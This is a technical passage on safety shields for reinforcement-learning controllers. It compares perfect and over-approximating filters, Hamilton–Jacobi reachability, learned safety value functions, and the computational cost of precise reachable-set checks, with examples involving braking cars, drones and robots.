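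The ray mask never reduces a derivative to zero, but a loose check makes the derivative smaller. For the robot's proposals above the centre of the certified set, the derivative is 0.6 with the loose check and 0.82 with the exact one. Training on the pendulum took about ten times as long with the ray mask as without a shield, and about five times as long with projection.

Both papers compare ways of handling a rejection, but neither varies how tight the certified set is. They therefore show how rejections in general affect learning, but don't measure how much of that effect comes from false rejections.

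### A theorem that rules out false rejections

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that shielding need not reduce performance at all. Their theorem concerns a filter φ that takes the state and the agent's proposal and returns the action to carry out. They call the filter perfect if, throughout the largest set of states that the controller can keep safe forever,

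φ(x, u) ∈ A_s(x) for every u, and φ(x, u) = u for every u in A_s(x).

The first condition is soundness. The second rules out any false rejection, with A_s(x) defined by that largest set. The theorem also assumes that training starts in this set, rewards are bounded, and neither the dynamics nor the filter changes over time. Three results follow:

- The system stays safe throughout training.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place.
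- If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best policy that never violates safety.

The proof of the last result rests on the fact that a perfect filter can output every safe action and nothing else. Let Q(x, u) be the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Then

max over u in A of Q(x, φ(x, u)) = max over u in A_s(x) of Q(x, u).

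In every state, choosing the best proposal is therefore the same as choosing the best safe action, so the two problems have the same optimal value.

A filter based on over-approximation fails the second condition if it rejects even one safe action. The robot's filter is not perfect, because it changes the safe action 0.35 to 0.25. Oh and colleagues refer to a "sufficiently permissive" filter in their abstract, but their proof covers only perfect filters, and they give no bound on the loss for imperfect ones.

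Part of the argument still applies to a sound filter that leaves certified actions unchanged, provided that a certified action is always available. Replacing A_s(x) with A_φ(x) shows that the agent can approach the best policy that uses only certified actions. How much worse this policy is than the best safe policy depends on the task. If the best action is 0.1, the robot loses no reward. If the reward is −(u − 0.35)², it loses 0.01 at x = 0.5, and the same loss at every step adds up to 1 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot gets a reward only for passing the second robot, the closed gap can leave it with no reward.

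A perfect filter is therefore sufficient but not necessary, because rejecting safe actions does no lasting harm if the best safe policy never uses them. However, the shortest route past an obstacle often requires those actions.

A time limit on the solver creates a separate problem. If a shield rejects an action because time ran out, its answer may depend on how busy the computer is. The theorem requires a shield to be a fixed function of the state and the proposed action, and such a shield is not, even if it seldom rejects anything.

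Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. Their filters use learned networks instead of over-approximated reachable sets. One filter simulates each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car stops safely within 100 steps. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and its returns matched or exceeded those of two standard algorithms without a filter.

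This filter also rejects some safe actions, because it rejects a proposal whenever its own fallback fails, even if another manoeuvre would have stopped the car. The results show that agents can still perform as well with such a filter as without one. They don't rule out that the rejections lowered the agents' return, because the comparison does not include the best return that a safe policy could achieve.

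## Checking from the current state or from a stored safe set

A run-time check can look up a safe set computed beforehand for all states, as grid shields do, or it can compute where the system could go from the measured state in the next few seconds before each action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls these explicit and implicit certificates. Looking up a stored set takes almost no time, but the set has to cover every state, so it is often coarse. A check from the current state covers only a small region around it and can treat that region precisely, but it has to finish before the next action is due.

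### One braking decision, two answers

A car that can brake at 5 m/s² is driving at 9.2 m/s and is 9.7 m from a wall. It needs 9.2²/10 = 8.46 m to stop, so it is still safe.

Suppose a stored table has cells of 1 m by 1 m/s and marks a cell as safe only if every state in it is safe. The car's cell covers distances from 9 to 10 m and speeds from 9 to 10 m/s. The worst case there is a car at 10 m/s with 9 m left, which would need 10 m to stop. The table marks the cell as unsafe, so a shield that uses the table rejects any action leading to that cell.

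An online check starts from the measurement. If the measured speed is accurate to 0.1 m/s, the car is travelling at 9.3 m/s at most and needs at most 8.65 m to stop, so the check accepts. It could also approve another 0.1 s at constant speed, which would add at most 0.93 m and bring the total to at most 9.58 m.

Smaller cells would also solve the problem. With cells of 0.5 m by 0.5 m/s, the worst case is 9.5 m/s with 9.5 m left, which needs only 9.03 m to stop. Over all speeds up to 10 m/s and distances up to 10 m, the coarse table excludes 14.5% of the safe states and the finer one excludes 8.1%. Using four times as many cells therefore recovers a little less than half of the safe states that the coarse table excludes.

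### Why the online check stays safe

An online check looks only a few seconds ahead, so it tests the proposed action together with a fallback manoeuvre that ends in a state where the system can safely remain, such as a standstill. It accepts this plan only if the computed reachable set avoids the unsafe set from beginning to end. A series of approved actions therefore cannot lead the car into a position with no safe way out.

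The proof is by induction and shows that the system has a verified plan at the start of every step.

1. At the first step, the system has a verified plan. A parked car, for example, can stay parked.
2. Suppose the system has a verified plan at the start of step k. The check now tests a new plan, made up of the agent's proposal and a fallback.
3. If the new plan passes, the system carries out its first step. The rest of the new plan is then a verified plan for step k + 1.
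4. If the new plan fails, or the check runs out of time, the system carries out the next step of the old plan. The rest of the old plan is then a verified plan for step k + 1. Once the fallback has ended, the plan is simply to remain stopped.

In both cases the system is safe during step k and has a verified plan for step k + 1, so it is safe at every step. The rest of a plan stays valid because its reachable set already contains every state that the disturbances could produce. This argument works for any agent, provided that the disturbance bounds hold and the predictions for moving obstacles cover the whole plan.

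A real vehicle keeps moving while it plans. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (2017) proves a version of this result that includes the planning delay. The vehicle must verify each plan over at least the planning time plus the stopping time. At 10 m/s, with 0.5 s for planning and 2 s for stopping, this is 2.5 s. The vehicle travels 5 m while planning and 10 m while braking, so its sensors must see at least 15 m ahead. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) applies the same rule to robot arms. If the planner finds no safe trajectory in time, the arm performs the braking manoeuvre from its previous plan.

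Some systems cannot stop, such as the model race car used by Wang and colleagues, which has a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s. Its fallback plan slows it almost to that speed while steering away from the edge of the track. The plan is complete when the car is moving slowly inside the track and heading along the edge or away from it.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The main method for computing stored safe sets in continuous state spaces is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the type of differential equation it solves. It gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the unsafe set, which is positive outside the set and negative inside it. The value function is

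V(x) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l(x(τ)) at any time τ ≥ 0.

V(x) is therefore the closest the system comes to danger under the best control and the worst disturbance. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set from which the controller can keep the system safe.

For the car, l is the distance d to the wall, and the best control is full braking, so

V(d, v) = d − v²/10.

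At 9.7 m and 9.2 m/s this gives 1.24 m, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

Most systems have no such formula. In discrete time, with f giving the next state for control u and disturbance w, the value function satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u, min over w, of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

A program starts with V = l and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. This resembles the search that removes cells from a safety game, except that it also records how much margin each state has. The continuous-time version shows how quickly each action uses up the margin. For the car, full braking leaves V unchanged, while coasting reduces it at v metres per second. A filter can therefore let the agent act freely until V is almost 0, then brake. Wang and colleagues warn that switching this late can make the motion jerky if the agent keeps steering towards the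 boundary.

Programs usually store V at grid points and interpolate between them. At a distance of 9.7 m, the car's value is 1.6 at 9 m/s and −0.3 at 10 m/s. Interpolating for 9.2 m/s gives 1.22, so the check accepts this state, which the table of cells rejected at the same 1 m/s spacing.

However, an interpolated value is an estimate, not a bound. It is slightly too low here because V curves downwards, but it would be too high where V curves upwards. The values at the grid points are also approximate, and although they converge to the exact values as the grid becomes finer, they may be too high on any given grid. A strictly sound shield would have to subtract an error margin, which would make it more cautious again.

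The size of the grid limits the method to a few state variables. Wang and colleagues used 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million, for the five variables of their race car. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that 101 points per variable make 10,201 points for two variables and more than 10¹² for six. At four bytes per value, a table for six variables would take over 4 terabytes. Halving the grid spacing also requires shorter time steps for numerical stability, so it multiplies the work by about 64 for five variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the usual limit at five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes.

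Within that limit, the method can be less conservative than propagating sets. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, point out that it aims to compute the optimal reachable set of a general nonlinear system without having to enclose sets in zonotopes or boxes. It also considers every possible control, whereas forward set propagation normally verifies one given controller.

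The result applies only to the unsafe set the program started from. Kochdumper and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of shields, because each new obstacle requires another computation.

The standard theory also assumes that the controller knows the exact state. For the braking car, the check can use the lowest value of V over all speeds that fit the measurement, since full braking is the best action at every speed. But a robot driving towards a pillar might have to swerve left from one possible position and right from another. Each position is safe on its own, but if the robot cannot tell them apart, there may be no action that is safe from both. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by verifying a fixed controller and treating the measurement error as another disturbance. If the controller is too complicated for them to compute its worst response exactly, they enclose its possible outputs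 in a box, which keeps the analysis sound but makes it more conservative.

### Learned value functions

For systems with more variables, researchers replace the grid with a neural network. DeepReach, the best-known method of this kind, trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states. This avoids the exponential growth of the grid but gives up the guarantee. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training penalises errors in both directions equally. The learned value can therefore be higher than the true one, and a shield may then treat an unsafe state as safe.

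Givens and colleagues' own method, ConDR, aims to train the network to underestimate the true value slightly, so that its errors lean toward classifying states as unsafe. The underestimate should be at most ετ, where ε is a chosen margin and τ is the length of the prediction. Another part of the training keeps the network's estimate from falling far too low. When Givens and colleagues left out both this part and the margin, the network classified every state as unsafe.

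The two methods were compared on a problem in which one aircraft has to avoid another that tries to hit it. The problem has three variables in relative coordinates and six in absolute ones. The collisions in the table come from flights against a learned opponent, and every flight started from a state known to be safe.

| | DeepReach, 3 variables | ConDR, 3 variables | DeepReach, 6 variables | ConDR, 6 variables |
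|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe | 0.22% | 0.09% | 1.23% | 0.06% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe | 0.59% | 0.71% | 0.32% | 0.65% |
| Flights with a collision | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

With six variables, ConDR wrongly excludes about twice as many safe states as DeepReach but wrongly accepts only a twentieth as many unsafe ones. Even so, 7.8% of its flights ended in a collision that an exact value function should have prevented. Having few misclassified states evidently doesn't guarantee safety against an opponent that steers towards them.

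A higher threshold can restore the guarantee. If the network's error in the equation never exceeds δ, a prediction of length T is safe wherever the learned value is above δT. But sampling cannot establish such a bound for every state. With 200,000 samples, Givens and colleagues obtained a δ that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the sampled domain. For three vehicles with nine state variables, the resulting threshold excludes 25% of the state space with ConDR and 38% with DeepReach. Nobody knows how much of the excluded space is unsafe, because the exact set is too large to compute.

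Formally verifying the network can provide a proof instead, but it may also exclude safe states. The method in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) first shrinks the region the network classifies as safe, because a smaller region is easier to verify.

Oh and colleagues compared the simulating filter from the previous section with one that only looked up a learned value function. The look-up filter used the same kind of fallback policy but allowed some violations during training, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. The simulating filter allowed none and also earned a higher return in the circling task. A single simulated run is enough only if the simulator predicts the car's motion accurately. With disturbances, the check would have to compute a reachable set.

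### Slicing sets computed in advance

A hybrid check does the slow part of the reachability analysis before the system starts. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) describes one such method, Reachability-based Trajectory Design. The designer chooses a family of trajectories, each identified by a parameter k. An offline program computes one set containing every combination of k and a position the robot could reach with that k, allowing for errors in following the trajectory. The online program then only has to find values of k that avoid the current obstacles.

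For example, suppose that each plan drives a robot at speed k for one second and then brakes it at 5 m/s², and that the robot deviates from the plan by at most 0.2 m. Its final position is at most

k + k²/10 + 0.2.

For speeds up to 10 m/s, the whole set extends to 20.2 m. If an obstacle appears at 8 m, the program slices the set by fixing k and finds that any speed up to 5.1 m/s is safe. The action-projection shield slices its polynomial zonotopes in a similar way, but it starts its analysis from the current state.

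The offline part has to allow for every state in which a plan might begin, so its bound on the tracking error is often wider than the current state requires. The robot also cannot use a safe trajectory outside the family. But the designer can build the fallback into the family. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (2023), every trajectory ends at zero speed, so a robot that follows one always has a braking manoeuvre ready.

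Another kind of hybrid uses a stored safe set as the end of an online prediction, so the plan only has to reach a state that the table marks as safe, rather than a standstill. After 1.5 s of full braking from 9.2 m/s, the car in the earlier example is moving at between 1.6 and 1.8 m/s and has between 1.4 and 1.7 m left. All these states lie in the cell from 1 to 2 m and from 1 to 2 m/s. The worst case in that cell needs only 0.4 m to stop, so the same coarse table that rejected the car at high speed marks the cell as safe.

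Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe set, can use the same idea. Wang and colleagues describe a version that starts from a small region known to be safe and enlarges it online by simulating a backup controller. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) compute a coarse, conservative safe set offline for a learned controller and refine it online near the current state. This recovers some regions that the coarse set excluded and improved success rates in simulated drone races, though the guarantee is probabilistic.

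Some hybrids update the stored set when conditions change. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) computes reachable sets as a function of the control and disturbance bounds, so a vehicle can switch to another set when the wind gets stronger. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) handles new obstacles by training a network that takes their positions and approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi solution in real time. The method also provides only a probabilistic guarantee.

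### Where online checks are more conservative

An online check must predict far enough ahead to cover the whole fallback. At 9.3 m/s the car takes 1.86 s to stop. If the check looks only 1.5 s ahead and requires a standstill, it rejects every speed above 7.5 m/s, even on an empty road. A longer horizon removes these rejections but needs more computation. It also gives the car's reachable set and the predicted sets of other vehicles more time to grow.

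Relying on a single fallback can cause even more false rejections. At 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s² takes 40 m. With the same acceleration sideways, the car shifts 2 m in 0.9 s while travelling 18 m forward. If the space beside an obstacle is clear and a 2 m shift is enough to pass it, a check that tests only braking falsely rejects states between 18 m and 40 m from the obstacle. A Hamilton–Jacobi safe set would include these states because it is computed over every available control. An online check can test several fallbacks and accept the action if one of them works, but each fallback adds another reachable set to compute.

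Time limits can also force a check to use coarse sets. Suppose the check for the car at 9.2 m/s has to bound the braking distance in n equal steps, as in the report's first braking example. For a speed of up to 9.3 m/s, the computed distance is

8.65 × (n + 1)/n m.

With eight steps this is 9.73 m, and the check rejects the state. With nine it is 9.61 m, and the check accepts it. A slightly slower processor could therefore change the result.

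The program in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) always has an over-approximation ready and refines it while time allows, to reduce false "unsafe" verdicts. Before each refinement, it must estimate whether it can finish by the deadline. It stops early with a larger set if the estimate is cautious, and risks missing the deadline if the estimate is optimistic.

### A drone that learns its disturbance bounds

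An online check computes new sets for every action, so it can use the latest information about disturbances. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues tested this in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026), using a small quadrotor in a narrowing canyon built in their laboratory. Air pushed back from the walls disturbed the drone more as the canyon narrowed. The drone's model has six state variables, and the team chose zonotopes over Hamilton–Jacobi reachability because zonotopes scale better.

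The check accepts an action if the predicted states avoid the walls and the drone could return from them to its present state. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over. Wide disturbance bounds make both conditions harder to meet because they enlarge the set of predicted states and shrink the set of states the drone can return from.

Hadjiloizou and colleagues flew the drone five times in each of two settings. In one, the check used fixed worst-case bounds on the disturbances. In the other, a regression model predicted the mean and standard deviation of the coming disturbances from recent flight data, and the check used bounds three standard deviations either side of the mean. They divided the canyon into 2 cm squares and calculated the share of actions that the check judged safe in each square the drone visited. The average share was 24.99% with fixed bounds and 63.1% with learned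 bounds.

Both settings used the same zonotope method, so the gain comes from the disturbance model, not from tighter set computations. Part of the gain may be indirect, because the agent learned to imitate the conventional controller and skipped a training step whenever the check rejected its action. With learned bounds it could train more often, which may have led it to propose more actions that passed.

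The guarantee holds only while the real disturbances stay within the learned bounds. Hadjiloizou and colleagues assume that a normal distribution describes the disturbances well enough, and they say the method does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone. Even if the distribution were exactly normal and the predictions perfect, each component of the disturbance would fall outside three standard deviations about once in 370 steps, or roughly once every seven seconds at the drone's 50 steps per second. Most of these deviations would be small and harmless, but the proof does not cover them.

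## What extra precision costs in computation

Every remedy described so far takes more computing time or memory. For example, a grid with 50 cells per dimension has 2,500 cells in two dimensions, 6.25 million in four and about 15.6 billion in six. Computing each reachable set for the bouncing-ball shield took about 20 ms. At that rate, finding the edges for a single action would take 50 s in two dimensions, 35 hours in four and almost ten years in six.

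### How the work grows

The table compares the main methods for a system with n state variables, N time steps and a disturbance set with o·n generators. The two rows on linear systems count only the work of handling the disturbances. These rows and the ones on directions and order reduction are based on Althoff and Frehse. The row on sparse polynomial zonotopes is based on Kochdumper and Althoff.

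| Method | Growth | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with m cells per dimension | mⁿ cells | Every cell is stored |
| Halving every side of a set s times | 2^(sn) pieces | No side is left whole |
| Zonotopes, linear system | About N(2o + 4)n³ operations | Fixed dynamics and step length |
| Support functions, linear system | About 2N(o + 1)n² operations per direction | Same |
| Convex set known to within ε on all sides | Up to about 1/ε^(n−1) directions | No direction matters more than another |
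| Order reduction of k generators | k·n·log k | Girard's method |
| Sparse polynomial zonotope, one quadratic map | n⁴ | Generators and factors grow only in proportion to n |
| Polynomial of degree μ in p factors | (μ + p)!/(μ! p!) terms | Every combination of powers occurs |
| Splitting on k neurons | Up to 2^k pieces | No combination is impossible |

For a disturbance box (o = 1) and 1,000 steps, Althoff and Frehse's full formula gives 6.4 million operations for 10 state variables and 6 billion for 100. A grid with only two cells per dimension would have over 10³⁰ cells for 100 variables. If the check only compares the set with one flat wall, a support function in one direction is enough. For 10 variables, this takes 430,000 operations, about a fifteenth as many as the whole zonotope.

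The n⁴ complexity of polynomial zonotopes depends on order reduction. Kochdumper and Althoff justify their assumption by noting that the program limits the number of generators. Without that limit, the work would increase much faster. The work also depends on the degree, since a full polynomial in six factors has 210 terms at degree 4 and 3,003 at degree 8.

The methods also differ in how much more computation they need to make the error ten times smaller. In six dimensions, a wrapping-free linear method needs about ten times as many time steps. Splitting a set before linearisation needs about 1,000 times as many pieces, because the error falls with the square of their width. A uniform grid needs a million times as many cells. When the time step causes the error, it therefore makes sense to try shortening it before splitting sets, and to try splitting before using a finer grid.

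Reachability analysis can handle the most state variables when the system is linear. According to *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (2017), zonotopes and support functions are efficient for up to several hundred variables. Beyond that, computing the matrix that advances the state by one step can take too long. The paper approximates the effect of this matrix in a much smaller space, called a Krylov subspace, and adds a bound on the error. This extends the analysis to several thousand variables with arbitrarily varying disturbances.

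### Settings that depend on each other

The time step, the number of generators, the polynomial degree and the number of splits all affect the error, and adjusting one to reduce one source of error can make another worse. For nonlinear systems, a shorter time step makes the linearisation error smaller, but the program then reduces the order of the set more often, and each reduction enlarges the set.

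Suppose the system's dynamics leave the size of a set of radius 1 unchanged over some period. Computing the whole period in a single step adds a linearisation error of 0.1, and dividing it into n steps adds 0.1/n² per step. Order reduction enlarges the set by a fixed percentage at every step. The table shows how much the two effects together enlarge the final set.

| Steps | Reduction adds 0.1% per step | Reduction adds 0.01% per step |
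|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10.6% | 1.1% |

Going from 10 steps to 32 makes the result worse with the looser reduction but better with the tighter one. Changing both settings brings the excess down to 0.6%, but an engineer who tried only shorter steps might conclude that the method can't do better than 2%. The tighter reduction keeps more generators, so each step also takes longer.

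The width of the set limits how much shorter time steps can reduce the error. If the linearisation error grows by 0.04 per second because the set is wide, ten steps of 0.1 s add 0.004 each and a hundred steps of 0.01 s add 0.0004 each, so the total is 0.04 either way. Cutting the set in half would reduce the total to about 0.01. In their work on nonlinear systems, Wetzlinger and colleagues also note that, for a starting set of fixed size, the accumulated error does not fall to zero as the time step does.

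Even for linear systems, the program has to divide its error allowance between the time step and order reduction. Wetzlinger and colleagues note that a larger share for order reduction lets the program remove more generators but leaves less for the time step, so the program needs more steps, which produce more generators. Their method for proving or disproving safety estimates both effects in advance and chooses the share that should keep the order lowest.

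### Tuning the settings automatically

Finding good settings by hand takes expertise and repeated trials. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and Althoff, 2020) suggests that this is probably the main reason practitioners don't use reachability analysis more widely. The paper's program for linear systems chooses the settings as it runs to meet an accuracy the user specifies. It verified the selected benchmarks faster than analysis with manually tuned settings did.

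The later algorithm for nonlinear systems needs no accuracy target. To predict how the linearisation error depends on the step length, it uses a ratio called the gain, which is the size of the error after a slightly shorter step divided by its size after the original step. If the error is proportional to the step length, shortening the step to 90% gives a gain of 0.9. If it is proportional to the square, the gain is 0.81. The algorithm then works as follows at each step:

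1. It computes a trial step over a short horizon h and measures the linearisation error.
2. It estimates how large the set would be at the end of h if it took n shorter steps instead. For the size r after each of these steps, it uses the formula r(j) = (1 + 2ζ)(a^(1/n) · r(j−1) + e(n)). Here a estimates how much the linear dynamics enlarge or shrink the set over h, e(n) is the predicted linearisation error per step, and ζ is the loss it allows for order reduction.
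3. It tries step lengths that are each 90% of the one before, until the estimated size starts to rise, and keeps the best.
4. It computes the actual set with that step length and uses the two measured errors to update the gain.
5. It merges small generators until a bound on the added distance reaches 0.05% of the diagonal of the box around the set.

The fifth step limits the loss from each reduction instead of fixing the number of generators, so the algorithm can keep more generators where the set has a complicated shape. The version that linearises the system also includes second-order terms if they reduce the error by more than a tenth in at least one direction.

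The estimates in the second step are rough because they treat the set as a single number and assume the dynamics stay the same over the horizon. A bad estimate can lead to a bad step length, but the result is still sound because the fourth step computes a proper enclosure.

One benchmark is a model of an algal bloom in which the state turns sharply after about 11 s. The algorithm shortened its steps to about 0.012 s at the turn and later lengthened them to about 0.4 s. It also kept the most generators there, 20 per state variable. Simulating the full 100 s with a fixed step of 0.012 s would have taken over 8,000 steps.

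### Adaptive and expert settings compared

Wetzlinger and colleagues compared the nonlinear algorithm's results with competition results from tools that experts had tuned for each problem. The table shows two of these tools, and smaller sizes are better. For the algal bloom, size is the volume of the final box in units of 10⁻²¹. For a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, it is the width of one variable's range.

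| Problem | Time, adaptive | Time, CORA | Time, JuliaReach | Size, adaptive | Size, CORA | Size, JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algae, uncertain start | 10.8 s | 16 s | 1.5 s | 7.8 | 1.2 | 33 |
| Algae, uncertain parameter | 12.4 s | 28 s | 3.9 s | 0.0035 | 0.022 | 6.5 |
| Algae, both uncertain | 18.6 s | 28 s | 3.0 s | 0.0086 | 0.020 | 10 |
| Enzymes, start ±0.01 | 3.9 s | 1.9 s | 1.1 s | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
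| Enzymes, start ±0.05 | 7.8 s | 8.4 s | 1.5 s | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Enzymes, start ±0.1 | 91 s | 38 s | 1.4 s | 0.068 | 0.116 | 0.033 |

CORA is the fairest comparison because it also runs in MATLAB. The adaptive algorithm was faster on four of the six problems and gave tighter sets on four, though not the same four. It therefore roughly matches an expert's settings and saves the trial runs needed to find them, which the table leaves out. For the enzymes with a start of ±0.05, though, its set was only the fourth tightest of the six tools tested. JuliaReach was the fastest throughout and gave the tightest sets for the two wider enzyme problems, so the choice of tool can matter more than the tuning.

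In further tests on ten systems, the version using polynomial sets took between 2.4 and 5.9 times as long as the linearised one. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the ratio of the width of 1,000 simulated end states to the computed width rose from 0.20 to 0.66, a large improvement. For a system of six water tanks, the ratio rose only from 0.75 to 0.77, although the run took 47 s instead of 13 s. The tanks' dynamics are close to linear, so linearising them leaves little error for a polynomial to correct.

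### Before deployment and inside the control cycle

Engineers can accept such times before deployment, even the 41 hours needed to compute the bouncing ball's guaranteed grid, because the program runs only once. But when a safety check runs inside a control cycle, a late answer counts as a rejection.

The drone in the canyon acted every 20 ms, and the one-tenth-scale car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* acted every 50 ms. None of the nonlinear runs above would fit in either cycle. The fastest, a genetic model with nine variables, took 0.7 s. The action-projection shield for traffic took 43 ms on average, which is below 50 ms, but the average does not show how many runs would be late.

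The program for the small car first covers the prediction with ten boxes. It then keeps halving the time step and recomputing, as long as it expects to finish the next pass in time. Each pass uses twice as many boxes as the one before and takes twice as long, so if the first takes 1 ms, five take 31 ms in total and six take 63 ms. A processor twice as fast would manage only one more pass. *Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a similar loop for each agent in a group.

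If a spurious overlap makes the check reject a safe action, the safety controller takes over the car. The original controller must then propose safe actions for 30 cycles in a row before it gets control back, which takes at least 1.5 s.

Longer computation can also cause rejections when it finishes on time. Kochdumper and colleagues reserve a fixed computing time, predict where the system could be at the end of it, and start the shield's analysis from that set. The more time they reserve, the larger this set is. Suppose a car brakes from 10 m/s at 5 m/s², as in the first example, so that n steps overestimate its stopping distance by 10/n metres. If each step takes 10 ms to compute and disturbances can shift the car by 1 m per second of computing, the total margin is

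10/n + 0.01n metres.

This is 1.1 m for 10 steps, 0.63 m for 32, and 1.1 m again for 100. Beyond about 32 steps, the added delay outweighs the benefit of the added precision.

### When more precision changes no verdict

A coarse set is enough to prove safety when the unsafe region is far away. The published loop for the small car keeps refining until its time runs out, although it could stop after the first pass that shows the action is safe.

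More precision also doesn't help if the true set touches or enters the unsafe region, and the computation needed rises steeply as the gap between them shrinks. For the braking car, proving safety takes more than 10 steps with a clearance of 1 m, more than 1,000 with 1 cm, and more than 10,000 with 1 mm. A check with a deadline should therefore use the fallback when the clearance is very small.

Between these extremes, it is best to add precision at the first step, cell or neuron that makes the verdict undecided. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to time steps. Its program prepares sets for a range of step lengths, each twice the one before, and begins with the longest. If the set for a step overlaps the unsafe region, the program halves the step and tries again from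 the same point. After four steps without a reduction, it doubles the length. The check fails only if the shortest step fails, and a run using that step throughout would then have failed too.

They compared it with two methods that use the shortest step throughout. The table gives the faster successful time of the two.

| System | State variables | Steps, fixed | Steps, adapted | Time, fixed | Time, adapted |
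|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 8 | 20,000 | 2,503 | 0.065 s | 0.018 s |
| Building | 48 | 10,000 | 239 | 0.146 s | 0.009 s |
| Heat flow | 200 | 20,000 | 28 | 4.71 s | 0.18 s |
| Space station | 270 | 33,334 | 1,042 | 2.87 s | 0.33 s |
| Electrical circuit (MNA1) | 578 | 50,000 | 971 | 123 s | 2.57 s |

The building comes closest to its limit early on, so the program needs short steps mainly then. Its longest step is 512 times its shortest. On the space station, one of the fixed-step methods was too imprecise to prove safety. Bjørn and colleagues say shorter steps would not necessarily have helped, because errors from the additional steps would have accumulated.

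The comparison does not include methods that adapt their steps to an error target, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from using the safety property. The results also apply to only one property, so a shield that handles moving obstacles would have to repeat the search in every cycle.

Going back a single step works here because the program computes each set from the starting set, so the error from an earlier long step does not carry forward. In most nonlinear methods, each set is computed from the previous one, and the error may have entered long before the overlap appears. For the algal bloom, a check that fails at 50 s might need shorter steps at the turn near 11 s. In such cases, the program should trace the error back to the step where it arose and identify whether linearisation, order reduction or a loose network bound contributed most.

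The equivalent in a grid is to split a cell on the border of the region already proved safe, after checking that the cell's edges are not false. In a network, it is to split the neuron whose triangle relaxation loosens the failing bound most, unless most of the error comes from the dynamics.
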